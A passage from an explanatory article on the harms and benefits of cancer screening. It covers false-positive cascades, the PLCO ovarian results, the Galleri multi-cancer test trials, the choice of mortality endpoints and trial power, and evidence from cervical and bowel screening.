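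Other specialists think the committee was too strict even with BRCA2 carriers. Ros Eeles, who led an international study of screening in such men, wants annual tests from age 40 to 69 and says stopping at 61 misses 42% of their cancers. But finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more deaths, and in the committee's model, testing every two years gave better results than testing every year.

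The UK National Screening Committee will keep its prostate cancer screening model open for three more years so that it can add new evidence (*The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open*, 2026). Much of this should come from TRANSFORM, a £42 million British trial that began recruiting in November 2025 and compares several ways of screening, including fast MRI scans and genetic tests. At least one in ten of the men it invites will be Black. Prostate Cancer UK, which funds most of the trial, hopes that early results could make the case for screening within two years. They could show whether newer methods lead to fewer needless biopsies and diagnoses, but judging by how long ERSPC took, any effect on deaths will probably take more than a decade to measure.

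## Cascades: what follows a positive or unclear result

Most people injured by PSA screening have cancer. Tests can also injure healthy people, because doctors follow up a positive or unclear result with further procedures, some of which are dangerous.

Mold and Stein (1986), in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, called such a chain a cascade. According to Medical Algorithms, an online reference that summarises their account, a cascade starts when a doctor or patient responds to a minor finding. That response leads to something that requires another, and each response is more complex, costly or risky than the last, until the patient suffers a harm that in hindsight was unnecessary. Later researchers use the word for any chain of further care that follows from one result, including chains that end in a useful discovery.

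### Why doctors keep testing

*Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) describes a healthy man of 30 who went for a routine check-up. His doctor heard a probably harmless heart murmur and ordered an ultrasound scan. The scan suggested high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, so the man saw a cardiologist and then went into hospital, where doctors passed a catheter into his heart and found that the pressure was normal.

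Each step was reasonable given the one before. An abnormal scan raises the probability of disease, so the next test may pass Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold even if the first one didn't. A doctor ordering the first test should therefore weigh the risks of everything that may follow, which is easy to forget when the test itself is painless and cheap.

Many cascades start with an incidental finding, a result that calls for action but is unrelated to the reason for the test. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American physicians about the last one they had dealt with. Of those who investigated further, 59% thought the finding was clinically important, but 44% also said they were following local or professional norms, and 31% were worried about a lawsuit. That worry has some basis, since almost a fifth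 of the respondents had been sued, and about one in nine of those had been sued over an incidental finding they had failed to follow up.

More than half of the physicians knew of no guideline for the case. Without a guideline, physicians have no agreed point at which to stop testing, and another test can always reduce the remaining uncertainty a little.

About 31% of the physicians saw at least one cascade a month that found nothing important, and 15% saw at least one a month that found something important. Most (87%) said that cascades had harmed their patients, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or cost, while 16% reported physical harm. Fewer than half of the invited physicians took part, and those who did may remember dramatic cases best. The survey also counts physicians rather than tests, so it can't show how often a given test starts a cascade.

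*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used insurance records to study 110,183 older Americans without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. Guidelines advise against routine heart tests before this low-risk operation, but 12,408 of the patients had an electrocardiogram anyway. Over the next 90 days, they had between 5 and 11 more heart-related tests, visits and other events per 100 people than the other patients. The extra care cost up to $35 million a year nationally, about ten times as much as the electrocardiograms. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates after annual check-ups, with about 6 extra events per 100 people after an electrocardiogram and 5 after a urine test.

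Most of the extra events before and after cataract surgery were harmless in themselves. On the higher estimate, there were 8 extra tests per 100 people but only 0.15 extra heart catheterisations. The patients also weren't randomly assigned to have an electrocardiogram. Total insurance spending was $1,707 higher per person in the group that had one, three times the $565 that the researchers attribute to cascades. A cheap test is unlikely to have caused all of that extra spending. The patients who had it probably already used more medical care, which may also explain some of the apparent cascade.

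### How false positives add up over repeated rounds

Most screening programmes repeat their test every year or two, so a healthy person has many chances of a false positive. If the chance in each round is f (which is 1 minus the specificity), and the rounds are independent, then the chance of at least one false positive in n rounds is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a specificity of 95%, 40% of healthy people will have a false positive within ten rounds. With a specificity of 90%, 65% will.

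The rounds aren't independent. A woman who had a false alarm last year because of dense breast tissue is more likely than others to have another this year. In the extreme case, the same 10% of women would have a false alarm in all ten rounds, and the other 90% would never have one. The total number of false alarms would be the same as if the rounds were independent, so correlation between rounds concentrates the harm on fewer women without reducing the number of work-ups.

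Using data from about 3 million American examinations, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) estimated that 56% of women screened every year with standard digital mammograms would have at least one false positive over ten years, compared with 38% of those screened every two years. A false positive would lead to a biopsy recommendation for 12% of the women screened every year and 7% of those screened every two years. Hofvind, Ponti and colleagues (2012) estimated a much lower risk of a false positive in European programmes, about 20% over ten two-yearly rounds, which take twice as long. Much of this difference comes from how readily radiologists call women back, which a programme can change without buying better machines.

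### The ovarian arm of the PLCO trial

A false-positive mammogram usually leads to more images and sometimes to a needle biopsy, but doctors who suspect ovarian cancer generally have to operate to find out whether it is there. *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality* (Buys, Partridge and colleagues, 2011) reports the ovarian screening results from PLCO, the American trial that also tested PSA screening. The trial offered women aged 55 to 74 in the screened group annual blood tests for CA-125, a protein that ovarian tumours can release, for six years and annual ultrasound scans for four. The median follow-up was 12.4 years.

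| | Offered screening (39,105 women) | Usual care (39,111 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancers diagnosed | 212 | 176 |
| Deaths from ovarian cancer | 118 | 100 |
| Deaths from other causes (except bowel and lung cancer) | 2,924 | 2,914 |
| Women with a false positive | 3,285 | – |
| Of these, women who had surgery | 1,080 | – |
| Of these, women with a serious complication | 163 | – |

About 8% of the women had a false positive. By the formula above, a specificity of roughly 98.5% in each of six rounds would produce that total. One in three of the women with false positives had an operation, and 15% of those operated on had a serious complication, such as an infection, a surgical injury, or a heart or lung problem (I.M. Matters, 2011). In all, 163 women had 222 such complications (Medical Xpress, 2011). In the screened group, 7.7% of women had ovaries removed, compared with 5.8% of the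 controls (Medical Xpress, 2011), so many of the operations would probably not have happened without screening.

The screened group had more deaths from ovarian cancer, though chance could explain the difference. The confidence interval for the death rate runs from 18% lower to 71% higher. If the most favourable figure were right, screening would have prevented about 18 deaths, with nine women having serious complications for each death prevented. Some women might accept that, but longer follow-up gives little support for a benefit of that size. Brewer reports later totals of 187 deaths in the screened group and 176 in the control group. Screening also didn't find the cancers much earlier. According to NEJM Clinician, 69% of the tumours found by screening were at a late stage, compared with 78% of those found in usual care.

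So in this trial the false positives did serious harm, and the true positives did no measurable good to set against it.

### A test built to raise few false alarms

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company Grail, looks for DNA from many kinds of cancer at once. Grail set the cut-off to give very few false positives. In the 2026 results of the PATHFINDER 2 study, 287 of the 35,878 people tested were positive, and 173 of those had cancer, a positive predictive value of 60%. Only 0.6% of participants had an invasive procedure, a figure that includes people who had cancer.

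The 114 false positives amount to about 0.3% of participants. If people took the test every year for ten years, the formula gives a cumulative false-positive risk of about 3%, compared with 56% for annual mammograms in the United States. By this measure, Galleri is much better than earlier tests.

The test achieves this by missing most cancers. In an analysis of the first participants, released in October 2025, the test found about 40% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. At that rate, it would have missed about 250 cancers while detecting 173. A negative result would then lower a person's risk of having cancer from about 1.2% to 0.7%. The test is weakest on early tumours, which release little DNA. PATHFINDER 2 had no unscreened control group, so it can't show whether finding the 173 cancers helped anyone. The randomised NHS-Galleri trial is better suited to show whether screening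 helps.

### False reassurance

Someone who hears "no cancer signal detected" may take it to mean "no cancer" and then ignore a symptom or skip a mammogram. This harm is hard to observe in a single patient because nobody knows when she would have seen a doctor without the test.

Trials that count deaths do capture the harm from false reassurance, though. If people died because a negative result made them delay seeking help, their deaths would appear in the screened group's total. The German neuroblastoma test missed 55 tumours without measurably raising deaths, so any harm from false reassurance was either too small to detect or cancelled out by lives saved.

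Negative results may also reassure people less than doctors expect. *'I'm fishing really'*, a study of British family doctors, cites research in which normal results made little difference to how reassured patients felt. But most of those patients had symptoms, and a healthy person who pays for a multi-cancer test may react differently. The trials also can't rule out harm from new tests that people might use instead of proven ones.

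### Are cascades the main harm?

It is tempting to conclude from the ovarian trial that cascades are the main way in which imperfect tests do harm. If every operation that follows a positive result counts as part of a cascade, this is true almost by definition, because overdiagnosis also does most of its damage through treatment. The claim is more interesting if it covers only the follow-up of false and unclear results. The programmes then differ:

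| Programme | False positives | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer (PLCO, 39,105 women) | 3,285, of whom 1,080 had surgery | 36 more cancers than in usual care, possibly by chance |
| Neuroblastoma (Germany, 1.48 million children) | 1,604 | About 100, some of whom had surgery or chemotherapy |
| Prostate cancer (UK committee's estimate per 1,000 men) | 72, of whom 6 had a biopsy | Up to 20, of whom 12 had treatment |

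False positives do more harm than overdiagnosis in ovarian screening and in heart tests on people who don't need them, because the disease is uncommon among those tested and a false alarm can lead to an invasive procedure. Overdiagnosis does more harm in neuroblastoma screening, and in PSA screening as British doctors would now do it. False positives outnumber overdiagnosed patients there, but most need only harmless follow-up, while overdiagnosed patients may have chemotherapy or lose their continence. Overdiagnosis also did more harm in thyroid screening in South Korea, where the tumours that surgeons removed were real.

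For mammography, whether false positives or overdiagnosis does more harm depends on how bad each one is. With the values that Groeneweg and colleagues use, a false positive is equivalent to losing about two weeks of healthy life. If 20% of 10,000 women have one, together they lose about 77 years. The UK panel estimated that 129 women are overdiagnosed per 10,000 invited. Overdiagnosis is therefore the greater harm if each of those women loses more than about seven months of healthy life through surgery, radiotherapy and living as a cancer patient. Many probably do, but with American rates of false positives the comparison would be much closer.

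Direct injury from a screening test matters mainly when the test is invasive, like colonoscopy, since blood and urine tests injure almost nobody.

### Fixed rules for the work-up

PLCO prescribed no protocol for follow-up and left it to each woman's own doctor, which *Ovarian cancer screening* lists among the trial's limitations. A programme can instead decide in advance what happens after each result, as lung screening programmes do when they use the size of a nodule to set the date of the next scan.

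Repeating the test is often the safest first step. *When Numbers Lie* describes a patient whose blood sample gave a falsely low reading for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Doctors gave the patient a transfusion and passed a camera into the stomach to look for bleeding, but found none. The report proposes that laboratories automatically repeat the test when an alarming result doesn't fit the patient's condition.

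A second, different test can remove most of the false alarms. In the first section's example, the first test produced 45 true positives and 498 false ones. If a harmless second test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 41 true positives and 50 false ones remain. The positive predictive value rises from 8% to 45%, but the second test misses another four or five cases.

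A large British trial of ovarian screening used this approach in one of its groups. An algorithm tracked changes in each woman's CA-125 level, and only women with a suspicious pattern had an ultrasound. According to *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, about 1% of this group had surgery because of a false positive, compared with 2.8% in PLCO, even though the British women had more rounds of screening. About 3% of those operations led to a major complication, compared with 15% in PLCO, though the trials may have defined complications differently.

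Another group in the British trial had ultrasound first. These women were also under a protocol, yet about 3% had unnecessary surgery. Written rules alone were therefore not enough, and the order of the tests probably explains much of the improvement. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) found no significant reduction in deaths in either group, so the programme wasn't worthwhile even with fewer false alarms.

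Rules also make it easier for doctors to stop testing, because a doctor who turns out to be wrong can point to an agreed rule instead of bearing the blame for her own judgement. In a survey by Ganguli and colleagues, two thirds of physicians thought recommendations printed on the test report would help limit cascades, while only 16% thought changes to how insurers pay for care would. But Ganguli and colleagues warn that guidelines sometimes lead radiologists to recommend follow-up, and doctors to order it, more often than they otherwise would.

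## Which outcome shows that screening works

Investigators can judge a screening test by the number of cancers it finds, their stage at diagnosis, deaths from the disease, or deaths from any cause. Counting cancers takes a year or two, while counting deaths takes much longer and requires more participants. But the quicker measures can improve without anyone living longer.

| Endpoint | How it can improve although nobody lives longer |
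|---|---|
| Cancers found | The extra cancers are harmless, or treating them earlier makes no difference |
| Stage at diagnosis | Doctors find tumours at an earlier stage, but these are no easier to cure |
| Deaths from the disease | Treatment kills other patients, or the people spared die of something else at about the same time |
| Deaths from any cause | Only by chance |

The number of cancers found and their stage at diagnosis are *surrogate endpoints*, early measures used in place of the outcome that matters. Large cancer screening trials have mostly relied on *disease-specific mortality*, the share of everyone in the group who die of the disease. Some critics want proof that screening lowers *all-cause mortality*, which counts every death. Even that leaves out quality of life, since a man left incontinent by needless prostate surgery counts the same as a man in perfect health.

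### The case for counting every death

To count deaths from one disease, someone has to decide what each person died of. Black, Haggstrom and Welch argued in 2002 that these decisions can bias a trial in either direction. If screening finds prostate cancer in a man who later dies of heart disease, a doctor may attribute his death to the cancer, which makes screening look worse than it is. If a woman dies of a blood clot after surgery for a tumour found by screening, and her doctor records only the clot, screening looks better than it is.

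Small errors in recording the cause of death matter because the differences between groups are small. Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests*, list the deaths in the European prostate trial after 13 years. Of the 15,369 invited men who had died, 355 had died of prostate cancer, about 90 fewer than expected from the control group's rate. If doctors had wrongly attributed just 45 of the 15,369 deaths (0.3%) to other causes, the true benefit would be half as large. Counting all deaths avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the cause.

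Screening can also cause deaths that nobody counts as deaths from the disease. Bretthauer and colleagues mention bowel perforations during colonoscopy, infections after prostate biopsy and heart attacks after prostate surgery. A cancer diagnosis may also lead to suicide or heart disease. Some people whom screening saves from cancer will soon die of something else, especially when the two illnesses share a cause, as lung cancer and heart disease often do in smokers.

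Such deaths certainly occur, but there is little evidence on how many. Despite the needless surgery in the ovarian arm of PLCO, each group had about 2,900 deaths from other causes. This suggests that screening did not cause hundreds of hidden deaths. We can't rule out dozens, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 150 between the groups.

The third argument is about what screening campaigns promise. Prasad, Lenzer and Newman objected in 2016 that campaigns tell the public that screening "saves lives", when trials have shown at most fewer deaths from one disease. The epidemiologist Paul Pharoah, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study estimating lifetime gained with cancer screening tests*, agrees that the data don't justify the slogan, although he thinks any fall in all-cause mortality would be too small to detect easily. A health service could meet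 this objection by changing its leaflets to say, for example, that a test lowers the risk of dying of bowel cancer, if that is what the trials found.

### The 2023 meta-analysis

Bretthauer and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million participants to find out whether people invited to screening live longer. They left out cervical screening because they found no suitable trials.

| Test | Relative risk of death from any cause (95% confidence interval) | Published estimate of days gained |
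|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy (a camera examination of the lower bowel) | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 110 (0 to 274) |
| Colonoscopy | 0.99 (0.96–1.04) | 37 (−146 to 146) |
| Test for blood in the stool, every year | 1.00 (0.98–1.03) | 0 (−164 to 110) |
| Test for blood in the stool, every two years | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | 0 (−55 to 55) |
| Mammography | 1.00 (0.95–1.04) | 0 (−190 to 237) |
| PSA test | 0.99 (0.98–1.01) | 37 (−37 to 73) |
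| Lung scans for smokers and former smokers | 0.97 (0.88–1.08) | 107 (−286 to 430) |

They concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests extend life, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy.

The days in the last column are much less reliable than the relative risks. Stephen Duffy, a screening researcher who worked on some of the trials, told the Science Media Centre that the study relied on "arithmetic manipulation of relative rates" instead of data on individual lifetimes. He has a point, because a 2% reduction in deaths does not mean that people live 2% longer. Bretthauer and colleagues multiplied the length of follow-up by the relative reduction in deaths, so 2% of 15 years became 110 days.

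In the sigmoidoscopy trials, 14.3% of the people invited to screening died, compared with 14.6% of the controls, so screening prevented about 3 deaths per 1,000 people. The three who were saved would each have to live an extra 100 years for the average gain across those 1,000 people to be 110 days. If they lived 12 years longer, the average gain would be about 13 days, close to the 15 days in an earlier summary of modelling studies that Bretthauer and colleagues cite. The same method also exaggerates the possible losses.

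Critics also questioned the choice of mammography trials. Duffy objected to the Canadian trial because of alleged tampering with its randomisation. Pharoah pointed out that the main analysis used only women over 50, whose relative risk was 1.00, compared with 0.99 for women of all ages. That 1% difference, though small, is about as large as anyone could expect.

### How many people a trial would need

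The *power* of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose that 10% of the control group die during a trial, that 3% of those deaths are from the disease, and that screening prevents a fifth of the deaths from the disease and causes no others. For 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

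where p₁ and p₂ are the risks of death in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| | Deaths from any cause | Deaths from the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without screening | 10% | 0.3% |
| Risk with screening | 9.94% | 0.24% |
| Difference | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
| People needed in each group | about 3.9 million | about 117,000 |

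Screening prevents the same number of deaths in both columns. With 117,000 people per group, there would be about 351 deaths from the disease without screening and 281 with it. Chance typically shifts that difference of 70 by about 25, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Preventing those 70 deaths would reduce total deaths from 11,700 to 11,630, but chance typically shifts the difference in total deaths by about 145, which could easily hide the reduction.

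If screening worked as assumed, a trial of this size would still have about a 93% chance of finding no significant fall in all-cause mortality. If screening did nothing, the chance would be 97.5%. Finding no significant fall is therefore very weak evidence that screening doesn't work.

The mammography result in the meta-analysis has the same problem. Breast cancer caused about 6% of deaths in the control groups. If screening prevented a fifth of those deaths, as the UK panel estimated, the relative risk of death from any cause would be about 0.99, well within the interval of 0.95 to 1.04. Even the trials of stool testing every two years, with almost 600,000 participants, can only rule out a change of more than about 1% in either direction.

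Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no cancer screening trial large enough to show an effect on all-cause mortality, and they don't call for an end to screening. They suggest using the upper ends of the intervals to judge whether even the largest plausible benefit would justify a programme. This is a reasonable use of their data, though the upper ends should come from the relative risks, not the estimates in days.

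The lack of power is also a problem for supporters of screening. If treatment killed 70 people in the imaginary trial, those deaths would cancel out the benefit. Disease-specific mortality might still show a clear success, and all-cause mortality would probably not reveal the harm. The best compromise is to use disease-specific mortality, add every death that can be traced to a test or treatment, and check all-cause mortality for large discrepancies.

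All-cause mortality is more informative when the disease causes a large share of deaths. In the control groups of the lung trials, lung cancer caused about a quarter of deaths. At that share, with the other assumptions unchanged, a trial would need about 55,000 people per group instead of 3.9 million.

### How stage at diagnosis can mislead

Even disease-specific mortality takes a long time to measure. Nitzan Rosenfeld, a cancer researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, estimates that a mortality trial of a new early-detection test would take close to two decades, by which time the test would probably be obsolete. Doctors can record a tumour's stage at diagnosis, and patients with early-stage tumours usually do better.

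However, a larger share of early-stage cancers does not show that screening works. Suppose that half of 100 cancers are late-stage and that screening finds another 50 harmless early ones. The late-stage share falls from 50% to 33%, although the number of people with late-stage cancer has not changed. A useful endpoint must therefore count late-stage cancers per person in the trial, not per cancer diagnosed.

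Even a fall in late-stage cancers may not mean fewer deaths. In UKCTOCS, the large British trial of ovarian screening, Menon and colleagues found about 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers among women whose screening began with a CA-125 blood test than among unscreened women. Yet after a median of 16 years, about 0.6% of women in each group had died of ovarian cancer. Perhaps the tumours that screening caught earlier were still too aggressive to cure, or perhaps too few women were diagnosed earlier to affect the death rate.

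### Two readings of NHS-Galleri

The NHS-Galleri trial tested the multi-cancer blood test described in the previous section. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77. Participants gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The laboratory tested half the participants' samples and stored the rest, so at first neither participants nor staff knew who was in which group. The test's manufacturer paid for the trial and helped design and analyse it.

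The main endpoint was the number of stage III and IV cancers of 12 types that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. At stage IV, the cancer has usually spread to distant organs. The planners' simulation had predicted about 20% fewer of these late-stage cancers.

| Cancers of the 12 types | Blood tested (71,122 people) | Blood stored (71,128 people) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
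| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03–1.30) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | – |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |
| Stage III or IV (main endpoint) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |

(The published counts for stages III and IV don't quite add up to the combined figure.)

Galleri and the existing NHS programmes together found 1,173 cancers of all types in the tested group, while the existing programmes alone found 290 in the control group. About half of Galleri's 1,801 positive results were correct. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that this share (the positive predictive value) fell from 58% in the first round to 46% in the third. Some fall was to be expected because fewer undiagnosed cancers remained.

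The manufacturer, GRAIL (2026), attributes the missed main endpoint to the first round of screening. It says the extra stage III cancers were partly tumours that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and partly tumours that the control group also has but that haven't been diagnosed yet. It considers the later rounds a better guide to a permanent programme. Stage IV diagnoses were 9% lower in the first round, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. Stage III and IV diagnoses combined were 19% higher in the first round, but 5% and 12% lower in the next two. The tested group also had fewer cancers diagnosed in an emergency (225 compared with 286), and patients diagnosed that way tend to do worse.

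Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist, told the Science Media Centre that the researchers had presented their findings far more positively than the results justified. The trial missed its main endpoint, and he called the explanation for the extra stage III cancers speculative. Under the trial's rules, formal testing stopped once the main comparison failed, so the fall in stage IV cancers is only descriptive. The confidence interval for that fall ends almost exactly at no effect, and it isn't corrected for the many other comparisons.

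The third-round figures may also make the test look better than it is. Follow-up after that round lasted a median of 17 months. Testing had already found some cancers that would have surfaced in the last few months of follow-up, and there was no fourth test to bring later cancers forward in their place.

GRAIL's explanation is plausible but covers only part of the increase. The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers of the 12 types and 161 more at stages I to III. If all 53 had been found at an earlier stage instead, more than 100 extra cancers would remain. Unless these are due to chance, either similar cancers will be diagnosed later in the control group or the extra cancers are cases of overdiagnosis. Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because people whose cancers such tests detected have had similar survival to other patients. But they accept that their data can't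 yet distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall in stage IV cancers also doesn't show that anyone will live longer. GRAIL points out that 64% of English patients with stage III bowel cancer survive for five years, compared with 11% at stage IV. If 20 patients moved from stage IV to stage III and survived at the same rate as other stage III patients, about 11 more of them would survive for five years. But their tumours may be more aggressive than is usual for stage III, and lead-time bias would inflate their survival. Stage IV cancers fell by more in UKCTOCS than in NHS-Galleri, but deaths did not fall.

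Experts have reached different conclusions about what to do in the meantime. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that an editorial published with the results gave an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. A day after the results appeared, GRAIL (2026) announced that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration had voted six to four that the test was effective, and seven to two that its benefits outweighed its risks. The advisers were considering whether the agency should approve the test, which is a lower bar than inviting a whole population to take it. The agency has not yet decided.

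### What longer follow-up could settle

The researchers will analyze cancer stage again with another 12 months of data, according to the NHS-Galleri trial's website. Unless the extra cancers found in the tested group were overdiagnosed, the control group's total should start to catch up, and the control group should eventually have more late-stage cancers than the tested group.

Sasieni and colleagues also plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, which ended in 2024. A large fall in deaths would settle the main question in the test's favour, but the trial may well be too small to detect a modest one. Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues, in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (2025), simulated the trial before its results were known. They estimated that a 6–23% reduction in late-stage cancers after three years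 would correspond to only 6–9% fewer cancer deaths after five.

If 1.5% of the control group die of cancer during the follow-up and testing prevents 8% of those deaths, the tested group would have about 85 fewer deaths. The trial would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting that difference. The real effect may be smaller still, because late-stage cancers have not fallen so far.

Testing the control group's stored blood could make the comparison more sensitive, because researchers could then compare deaths only among people who tested positive in each group. This would exclude the deaths of people whose cancer the test missed, which early detection could not have prevented and which mostly add noise. It would also exclude anyone who ignored symptoms after a negative result, so researchers would still need to compare deaths in the two full groups to look for harm from false reassurance.

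## Cervical, bowel and lung screening: why imperfect tests paid off

It will take years to learn whether Galleri prevents deaths. There is already good evidence that screening for cervical, bowel and lung cancer prevents deaths, although the tests make many errors. A cervical smear misses more than a third of the lesions it is meant to detect, and in the largest lung trial 96% of positive scans were false alarms.

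### Cervical screening

A lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus, causes almost all cervical cancers. The infection first produces precancerous lesions, which pathologists grade from 1 (mildest) to 3. A laboratory examines cells from the cervix under a microscope in a smear test or, in the newer HPV test, checks for the virus.

Cochrane's *Human papillomavirus (HPV) test compared to the Papanicolaou (Pap) test* pooled 40 studies of how well the two tests detect cervical lesions of grade 2 or worse. Conventional Pap smears had a sensitivity of 62.5% and a specificity of 96.6%, while the most widely studied HPV test scored 89.9% on both. If 20 of 1,000 women have such a lesion, one round of smears will miss seven or eight of them and raise about 33 false alarms.

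The slow growth of lesions reduces the damage from misses. A lesion takes about 10 to 20 years to become cancer, so a later smear can still catch it. The formula for repeated false positives also works for detection, with the sensitivity in place of the false-positive rate. If the errors were independent, three smears would catch 95% of lesions. The real figure is lower, since a lesion that is hard to sample once may be hard to sample again. Repetition also adds false alarms, and with seven smears in a lifetime, more than a fifth of healthy women would have at least one. Repeated testing can't help with a tumour that becomes incurable between two tests, as some neuroblastomas do.

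The best-known evidence that cervical smears prevent deaths comes from the Nordic countries, which organised their screening very differently from one another. *Trends in mortality from cervical cancer in the Nordic countries* (Läärä, Day and Hakama, 1987) compared death rates in 1965 and 1982.

| | Organised screening | Fall in cervical cancer mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Nationwide, with the widest age range | 80% |
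| Finland | Nationwide | 50% |
| Sweden | Nationwide | 34% |
| Denmark | About 40% of the population | 25% |
| Norway | About 5% of the population | 10% |

Nobody assigned these countries to screening at random, and Iceland is so small that a few deaths can change its rate a lot. But later figures support the pattern. *Screening for cervical cancer* (Nygård, 2011) reports that Finland and Norway both had about 15 new cases per 100,000 women in the 1960s. By the 1990s Finland had fewer than 4 and Norway still had 13. Norwegian women could get smears too, but the country had no organised programme until 1995, after which its rate fell to 9. Sexual behaviour or treatment could explain both declines only if it had changed at just the right time in each country.

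Invitations matter because about half of Norway's cervical cancers occur in the 20% of women who don't attend screening. If those women had the same underlying risk as everyone else, screening would be cutting the risk of cervical cancer by three quarters. Their underlying risk is probably higher, so the true effect is smaller.

### One HPV test in rural India

*HPV Screening for Cervical Cancer in Rural India* (Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 groups of villages to a single HPV test, a single smear, a single visual inspection of the cervix after applying acetic acid, or usual care. The women were aged 30 to 59, and almost none had ever been screened. The table shows deaths after eight years.

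| | Women | Deaths from cervical cancer | Deaths per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV test | 34,126 | 34 | 1.0 |
| Smear | 32,058 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Visual inspection | 34,074 | 56 | 1.6 |
| Usual care | 31,488 | 64 | 2.0 |

The HPV test roughly halved deaths from cervical cancer (hazard ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.83), preventing about one death for every 970 women invited. Chance could explain the smaller differences in the other two groups. Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly in any group.

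Suba, Cibas and Raab (2020), in *HPV Screening for Cervical Cancer in Rural India*, a letter about the trial, object to the conclusion that only an unaffordable test is better than nothing. They have a point, because the investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of deaths, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It also provides little evidence about repeated smears. Still, screening found as many grade 2 or 3 lesions in the smear group as in the HPV group, so the number of missed lesions alone doesn't explain the difference in deaths. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that the HPV test found more of the lesions that were likely to become malignant. Eight women with a negative HPV test later developed invasive cancer, compared with 22 with a negative smear.

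The HPV test had not yet prevented cancers in these eight years. The HPV group had 127 cases and the usual-care group 118, almost the same rate, but only 39 of the 127 were at stage II or beyond, compared with 82 of the 118. So the early benefit came from finding existing cancers while doctors could still cure them. Any benefit from removing precancerous lesions would appear later.

### Treating lesions that would have disappeared

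Doctors treated 413 women in the HPV group for precancerous lesions. If the HPV group had died at the same rate as the usual-care group, about 35 more women would have died, so doctors treated roughly 12 women for each death prevented. Almost half of the 413 had only grade 1 lesions.

Many grade 2 lesions are harmless too. *Clinical course of untreated cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 2 under active surveillance* pooled studies of women whose doctors monitored these lesions instead of removing them. After two years, 50% of the lesions had regressed, 32% had persisted and 18% had progressed, mostly to grade 3. Only 15 of the 3,160 women developed invasive cancer, 13 of them at the earliest stage, according to *The Role of Methylation of Host and/or Human Papillomavirus (HPV) DNA*.

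By the definition in the third section, cervical screening therefore overdiagnoses on a large scale. It can still be worthwhile because the usual treatment, freezing the lesion or cutting it out with a heated wire loop, is minor. Across the three screened groups in India, doctors treated almost 1,600 women for precancerous lesions. Of all the women treated, 123 had mild complications, and one lost her uterus after uncontrolled bleeding.

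Even minor treatment carries risks. *Predictors for regression and progression of actively surveilled cervical intraepithelial neoplasia* notes that cutting out lesions is associated with a higher risk of premature birth in later pregnancies. Several guidelines now let young women with grade 2 lesions choose monitoring instead, for up to two years.

### Bowel screening

Most bowel cancers grow slowly from polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. Cancers and large polyps sometimes bleed, so laboratories can screen for them by testing stool for blood. In 2014, Imperiale and colleagues compared a modern stool test with colonoscopy in about 10,000 Americans. The test detected 74% of cancers but only 24% of advanced polyps, with a specificity of about 95%. Five rounds would detect 75% of those polyps if the errors in each round were independent, but some polyps never bleed enough to be detected.

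Randomised trials show that even early, crude stool tests prevent deaths from bowel cancer. In a Minnesota trial of 46,551 people, deaths from the disease were 32% lower after 30 years among those offered annual tests and 22% lower among those offered a test every two years. Deaths from all causes were the same in all groups. Healthcare in Europe's *New study shows effectiveness of bowel cancer screening* (2026) reported up to 43% lower risk among participants in a Swedish programme. That figure is probably too high, because it applies only to people who chose to take part.

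Sigmoidoscopy examines only the lower bowel, but a doctor can remove polyps during the procedure. HealthDay's *Sigmoidoscopy Screening Can Reduce Colorectal Cancer Incidence, Death* (2026) reports the 23-year results of a Norwegian trial that compared 20,552 people invited once for screening with 78,102 who were not invited.

| | Men invited | Men not invited | Women invited | Women not invited |
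|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed bowel cancer | 4.3% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Died of bowel cancer | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

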